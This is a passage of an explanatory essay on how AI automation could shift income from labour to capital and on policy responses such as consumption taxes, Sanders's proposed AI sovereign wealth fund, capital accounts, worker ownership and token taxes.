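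He still expects labour's share to fall, because the range of machine-made goods keeps growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and tents and would spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing that they would buy cars and phones instead. The original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as rivals invented other drinks, even though Coca-Cola has a famous name and controls its own supply. Human services also take up time, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might not go to an average concert even if it were free.

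The preferences of the wealthiest people may matter most, because their spending counts for more. Someone who mainly wants to build rockets or be the richest person in the world won't spend much on human company, and will save more than someone who does. Imas counters that economists lack the data to predict how much people would pay to keep a human involved. That seems right, and it is a problem for Trammell's forecast as well as the hopeful one.

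The law could reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs, such as judge and priest, that society keeps for humans even though machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but the jobs would have to employ a large part of the workforce, far more people than any country needs as judges. Imas says licensing rules and the need to hold somebody responsible will protect other professions for a time. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because places that let AI do the work would outcompete those that didn't.

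Robots could also lag behind software. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a lot of computing. If AI did most office work while robots were still clumsy, people would keep the physical jobs, but former office workers would compete for them too. Korinek and Suh describe a similar bout of automation, in which wages collapse first and recover later.

Finally, new tasks for people could help support labour's share of income. Even without them, that share stays at about 40% in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which assumes that people always keep some tasks and that machines can't fully make up for a shortage of human work. The simulation can't test whether these assumptions will hold. Ownership can shift a long way even while labour keeps a large share. In the simulation, if a country pays foreign companies for its AI, foreigners end up owning about 70% of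 its capital, even if those payments stay at about an eighth of output.

Average pay in the remaining jobs would be a poor guide to how workers overall were doing. Edhan and Hellman show that it can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks because there are fewer jobs for people.

### Would governments still need their people?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, that people who are no longer needed as workers would also lose political power. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which a government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people, keep them healthy or listen to them than one that depends on taxes from workers. They expect that governments and companies would both invest less in people if AI did the work.

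Governments now depend on workers for tax revenue. Across the OECD's mostly rich members, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, according to the simulation paper, and the profits that would replace those wages are usually taxed less.

Oil states are a mixed precedent. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates need little tax from their citizens but still spend heavily on schools, health care and public jobs for them. Those citizens have little say in how their country is run. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one while saving much of the money in a public fund. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found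 that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic.

The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because those states still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI and robots might replace these people too. Norway also still relies on most of its adults to work, so it doesn't show that a democracy can survive without needing their labour.

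AI also differs from oil in who owns it. Oil lies under a state's own territory, so the government can usually take a large part of the income. AI mostly belongs to private companies, and many countries will import it. The governments of those countries could lose taxes on wages without gaining anything like oil money, which would leave them unable to look after people even if they wanted to.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They say redistribution should become easier while it lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people whose labour nobody needs can still have power if they are able to cause destruction. The reader who doubted that humans would own the capital doubted this too, arguing that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines,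 and that a government that feared such attacks would have a reason to want fewer people or to control them more closely.

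## Which proposals would spread the income or ownership of AI?

Governments could tax the income from AI and pay out the revenue, give more people shares in the companies that earn that income, or change who controls the technology. No one has yet received a payment or a share under any of the main US proposals from 2026. The payments would be small at first. At current valuations, a public fund that owned a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each American adult about $41 a year.

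| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who votes on company decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax with equal cash payments | Anyone who spends | Everyone | No change |
| Tax on capital or computing | Owners, and workers too if investment falls | Whoever the government chooses | No change |
| Public fund | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the government buys the shares | The public | The fund's managers |
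| Personal capital accounts | Governments, employers or AI companies | Account holders | Usually investment managers |
| Worker ownership | Employers, lenders or the workers themselves | The firm's staff | Staff, if their shares carry votes |
| Public models and computing power | Taxpayers | Researchers and firms that use them | No change |
| Competition rules | Shareholders of dominant companies | Customers | No change |

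### Taxes when there is less pay to tax

The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how taxes should change as AI takes over more work. They start from the limits of taxing pay. If s is labour's share and e measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a tax on pay can raise, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + e × s)

If e is 0.5, a tax on pay can raise at most 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output. If labour's share fell to about 29%, a tax on pay alone would need a rate of 87% to raise that much, and below that share no rate would be enough.

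Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move first to consumption taxes, such as a sales tax. Suppose a tax adds 25% to every price, so that $100 buys only $80 worth of goods. It takes a fifth of people's buying power, whether their money comes from wages, dividends or an old fortune. It also doesn't reduce the reward for saving. At a 5% return, someone who waits a year can buy $84 worth of goods instead of $80, which is still 5% more. A 40% tax on the return would cut it to 3%.

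If the government pays out the revenue from a consumption tax equally, anyone who spends less than average gets back more than they paid. This addresses the usual objection that the tax takes a larger share of poor people's income because they spend more of it. A bigger problem is that high rates encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%, before any extra payments. An owner who reinvests nearly everything would also pay little for years, while keeping the influence that wealth brings.

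Whether to tax capital depends on the kind of income it earns. The furniture maker's owners earn a normal return of $100,000 a year and another $150,000 of economic rent. A tax that took $100,000 of the rent would still leave them more than a normal return, so they would have no reason to close. A tax on the normal return would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would use one only if consumption taxes couldn't raise enough revenue.

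Rent is hard to identify in a risky business. Suppose investors put $1 billion into an AI developer that has a one in ten chance of being worth $12 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. If it succeeds, the $11 billion profit looks like rent. But a 50% tax on that profit would reduce the average outcome from $1.2 billion to $650 million, which is less than the amount invested, so nobody would have invested. Refunding half of every failed investor's loss would solve this, but few governments would want to pay those refunds.

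The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. A tax on chips or robots discourages investment. A tax on the tokens that AI developers bill for works like a consumption tax when a household pays it, but makes furniture more expensive to produce when a furniture maker pays it. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses and collect the tax when somebody buys the furniture. Taxing robots might also push inventors towards tools that help workers, but Korinek and Lockwood note that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

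Their last stage is more speculative. AI systems might come to own most capital and use its output for purposes other than human consumption, so a consumption tax would miss it. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself, taking enough for people to live on but leaving enough for it to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is about 4% a year of what the systems own, the same rate at which people discount the future. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11%.

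### Is the tax base really at risk?

The think tank ITIF argued in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) that governments shouldn't redesign their taxes for a fall in labour's share that probably won't happen. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. It also calculates that US tax revenue would drop below its starting level of $4.7 trillion only if labour's share fell from 57% to below about 52% in one year, or to below about 21% over ten years. Over the past 73 years, the share fell by an average of only 0.1% a year.

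This is good evidence that revenue in dollars will keep rising, but governments also need revenue to keep up with their costs. ITIF's figures imply that the economy grows about 4.5% a year, roughly half of it from inflation, so after ten years it would be 55% larger in dollars. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion, it would fall from 17% of output to 11%, while public salaries, pensions and medical bills would rise.

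ITIF's calculation also errs in the other direction, because it subtracts the tax lost on wages but adds nothing for tax on the profits that replace them. If labour's share fell by ten percentage points, the government would lose 1.7% of output at ITIF's 17% tax rate on labour income. Taxing the extra capital income at 10% would recover 1% of output, leaving a gap of 0.7%. The US could close a gap that size with ordinary tax changes, so ITIF is probably right about moderate declines. A fall in labour's share to 20% or 30% would be a different problem, and past averages are weak evidence about whether AI could cause one.

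ITIF also warns that taxing capital would reduce investment and research. Korinek and Lockwood largely agree, which is why they prefer to tax consumption.

### A public fund for AI shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching US bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares. A public fund would hold the shares and could start by paying out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 per person. The tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Companies with other businesses would have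 to split off the AI part.

Existing shareholders would bear the cost. A company with 100 shares could give the fund a 50% stake by issuing it 100 new ones. The company would lose no cash, but its founders, staff and investors, including pension savers, would own half as much of it as before. Because the fund would own half of the shares, its payments would shrink if the share price fell. Sanders's office is therefore misleading when it says the companies would bear any losses from a fall in their value.

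The fund would also vote its shares. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and once confirmed by the Senate, they could use those votes to block decisions they considered harmful. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. The worry is reasonable, since the government would make more money when AI companies charged higher prices while also writing their safety and competition rules. Even small stakes could have this effect. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

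In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public deserves a share of the wealth from AI because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which requires voting shares. A fund with non-voting shares would keep the government from interfering in company decisions, but the public couldn't use it to slow AI down, and the fund would still profit from high prices.

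Investors might also fear a second tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected, one-time tax on existing wealth can't discourage investment that has already happened, but a government can't easily convince people that it won't repeat the tax. If companies that later reached $200 million in sales also had to hand over half their shares, some would try to stay below the threshold.

The legality of a tax paid in shares is also uncertain. The LPE Project, which supports the idea, cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But that was a state tax, and the Constitution places limits on federal property taxes that don't apply to states.

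President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes instead. On 5 June he told reporters that Americans could become partners in AI companies and that "we'll look into that", according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year. Fortune (2026) reported that he told Sanders he couldn't support 50%. In July he was suggesting 5% from each leading company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

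As of June, the White House hadn't said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary favoured a public fund, while the treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The talks don't appear to have led to an agreement. Shareholders would pay for voluntary stakes too, and the companies may expect friendlier regulation in return.

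OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund that would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, and taxes on companies' AI earnings. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

### What would a fund pay?

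Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a sale of shares to private investors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A fund that owned 10% of both companies would hold shares worth about $275 billion. If it paid out 4% a year, it would distribute about $11 billion annually among about 270 million American adults.

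| Combined value of the companies | Fund's 10% stake | Yearly payout at 4% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (about half the current value) | $140 billion | $5.6 billion | $21 |
| $2.75 trillion (current value) | $275 billion | $11 billion | $41 |
| $14 trillion (all companies in the Sanders bill, by his estimate) | $1.4 trillion | $56 billion | $207 |
| $50 trillion | $5 trillion | $200 billion | $741 |

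The payment rises and falls in proportion to the valuation, which can change quickly. Shortly before its listing, Anthropic was aiming for between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion, according to The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*, and there had been earlier talk of $2 trillion. The payment would be $11 higher at $2 trillion than at $1.26 trillion. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is only a target, and it has been reduced. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, says OpenAI is in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous sale.

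Neither company earns enough to pay $11 billion in dividends to a fund that owns a tenth of it, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 4% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 10% to 6.6% after ten years. The payment would stay at $41 only if share prices rose by a little over 4% a year.

One percentage point of US output is worth about $330 billion a year, or roughly $1,200 per adult, so the $41 would offset a fall in labour's share of only about 0.03 percentage points. For a 10% stake to pay every adult $10,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth $675 trillion, several times what all American households own today.

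Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy. But a fund that owns shares only in AI developers would provide little insurance if most of the gains went to chip makers, landlords or the firms that use AI. A fund that owned a little of every company would cover more of these possibilities, though it still wouldn't own the landlords' land.

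### Shares for individuals and workers

Capital accounts give people shares of their own instead of a claim on a public fund. "Universal basic capital" would give everyone such a stake. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says the US should extend its new accounts for children to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in occupations exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, and holders could withdraw money to retrain or move.

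The accounts' main weakness is slow growth. A $1,000 deposit earning 5% a year after inflation is worth about $2,400 after 18 years, which wouldn't support anyone for long. Anthropic accepts this and says the accounts have to start early and come with income support. Poorer people are also more likely to need the money soon. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply. Locking the accounts prevents such sales, but it also stops people from using the money when they lose their jobs.

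Anthropic recommends the accounts even if unemployment stays at around 5%. It reserves bigger changes for unemployment above its historical peaks, and lists them only as candidates: higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, levies on AI use, a basic income, public funds and shares for workers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a little more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He suggests paying for long-term income support with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. The framework's main trigger could miss the problem, because labour's share can fall a long way while unemployment stays low, though Anthropic says governments should watch labour's share too.

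Worker ownership gives the money AI saves to the people whose work it changes. If the furniture maker's ten employees owned the firm equally and AI saved it $50,000 a year, each would gain $5,000, whether the firm paid it as wages or as profit. They would also decide together whether to replace anyone. But they would have their jobs and their savings in the same firm, and could lose both if it failed. The firm could reduce that risk by letting them put part of their savings elsewhere. Worker ownership would do less for people the firm hasn't hired, because existing owners might well prefer larger dividends to hiring a junior employee.

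In the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), issued on 21 May, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to look for ways to support employee-owned companies, and to review the use of severance pay and shares to compensate workers who lose their jobs. He also asked for advice on directing some of AI companies' revenue to projects of public benefit. The order is often linked to universal basic capital, but it doesn't contain the phrase, and it creates no payment, tax or account. The deadlines for this work passed in October and November, but the agencies report to the governor, and California doesn't seem to have published the results.

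In June, California Governor Gavin Newsom called for a national tax on billionaires and a public stake in AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*. But he opposed a similar tax in California, and in October he backed a ballot measure to stop it and ban future wealth taxes, Kuang (2026) reported in *Gavin Newsom backs measure to kill the billionaire tax*. A billionaire can avoid a state tax, but not a national one, by moving to Nevada, which helps reconcile the two positions.

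### Changing who controls the technology

A government could build its own models or provide computing power to researchers and small firms. Newsom asked for advice on securing computing power for projects that serve the public. A public developer wouldn't have to spend as much as the big cloud companies. Many governments could afford the roughly $140 million of computing that a large training run needs, plus staff and failed experiments. They would have to keep paying for new models, though, because a year-old model may have few users.

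If public models were good enough for customers to switch to, they would limit what private developers could charge. Competition rules also aim to limit prices, but without public money, for example by blocking mergers or making it easier to move records between suppliers. These rules may also do more for workers than a small public fund would, since automation in the furniture example barely raised wages when a sole supplier kept the saving. Unlike rules that make switching easier, breaking up developers could raise prices, because each would have to recover the cost of training from fewer customers.

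Competition and public ownership can conflict. If rivals force an AI company to halve its prices, customers gain but the public fund's shares lose value. A government that relied on the fund for popular yearly payments might be slow to allow such competition.

Collective ownership of AI can mean public ownership, or it can mean that the people who supply data or know-how jointly own what a company builds from their contributions. One person's data are worth little alone, so a trust could negotiate for all the contributors and spend the income on shared services. Its hardest task would be deciding who belongs, since models are trained on data from people in every country, including many who have died.

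### Countries without a leading AI company

Most countries can't make AI companies pay tax in shares, because the companies are based elsewhere. *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), from the British research institute IFOW, makes this point about Britain. IFOW is more worried that foreign suppliers are learning from British workers. It says many standard contracts don't stop a supplier from training new models on data about how a customer's staff do their jobs. It wants firms to negotiate protection against this and the government to treat workers' know-how as a strategic asset. A single firm has little bargaining power, so an industry might do better by negotiating together.

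A country that imports AI can tax it at the point of sale, wherever the developer is based. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes such a charge on each use of a model. Who bears the tax depends on competition between suppliers. Suppose a foreign AI system does a job that would otherwise cost a local firm $100, and the government adds a $5 tax. A supplier without rivals that was charging the full $100 would have to cut its price to $95 to keep the customer, so its foreign owners would bear the tax. If competition had already brought the price down to $10, close to the supplier's costs, the local firm would pay $15.

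A token tax therefore works well only for taxing foreign monopoly profits. Firms could also avoid it by running downloaded models on their own computers, and the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies.

Any country with savings can buy AI shares, now that Anthropic's trade publicly. But the price already includes the profits investors expect, so the country gains only if AI companies do better than that. A 1% stake in Anthropic would cost Britain about $15 billion and, at a 4% payout, provide about $11 a year per adult. The shares might still be useful insurance for a country whose call centres or software exporters could lose business to AI, but many of the countries most exposed in this way have little money to invest.

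Governments can most easily tax the gains from AI that stay in their own country. If AI makes local firms more profitable or raises rents on a busy street, the government can tax the profits and the land regardless of where the model was made. When AI suppliers compete hard, these local gains may be most of the total.
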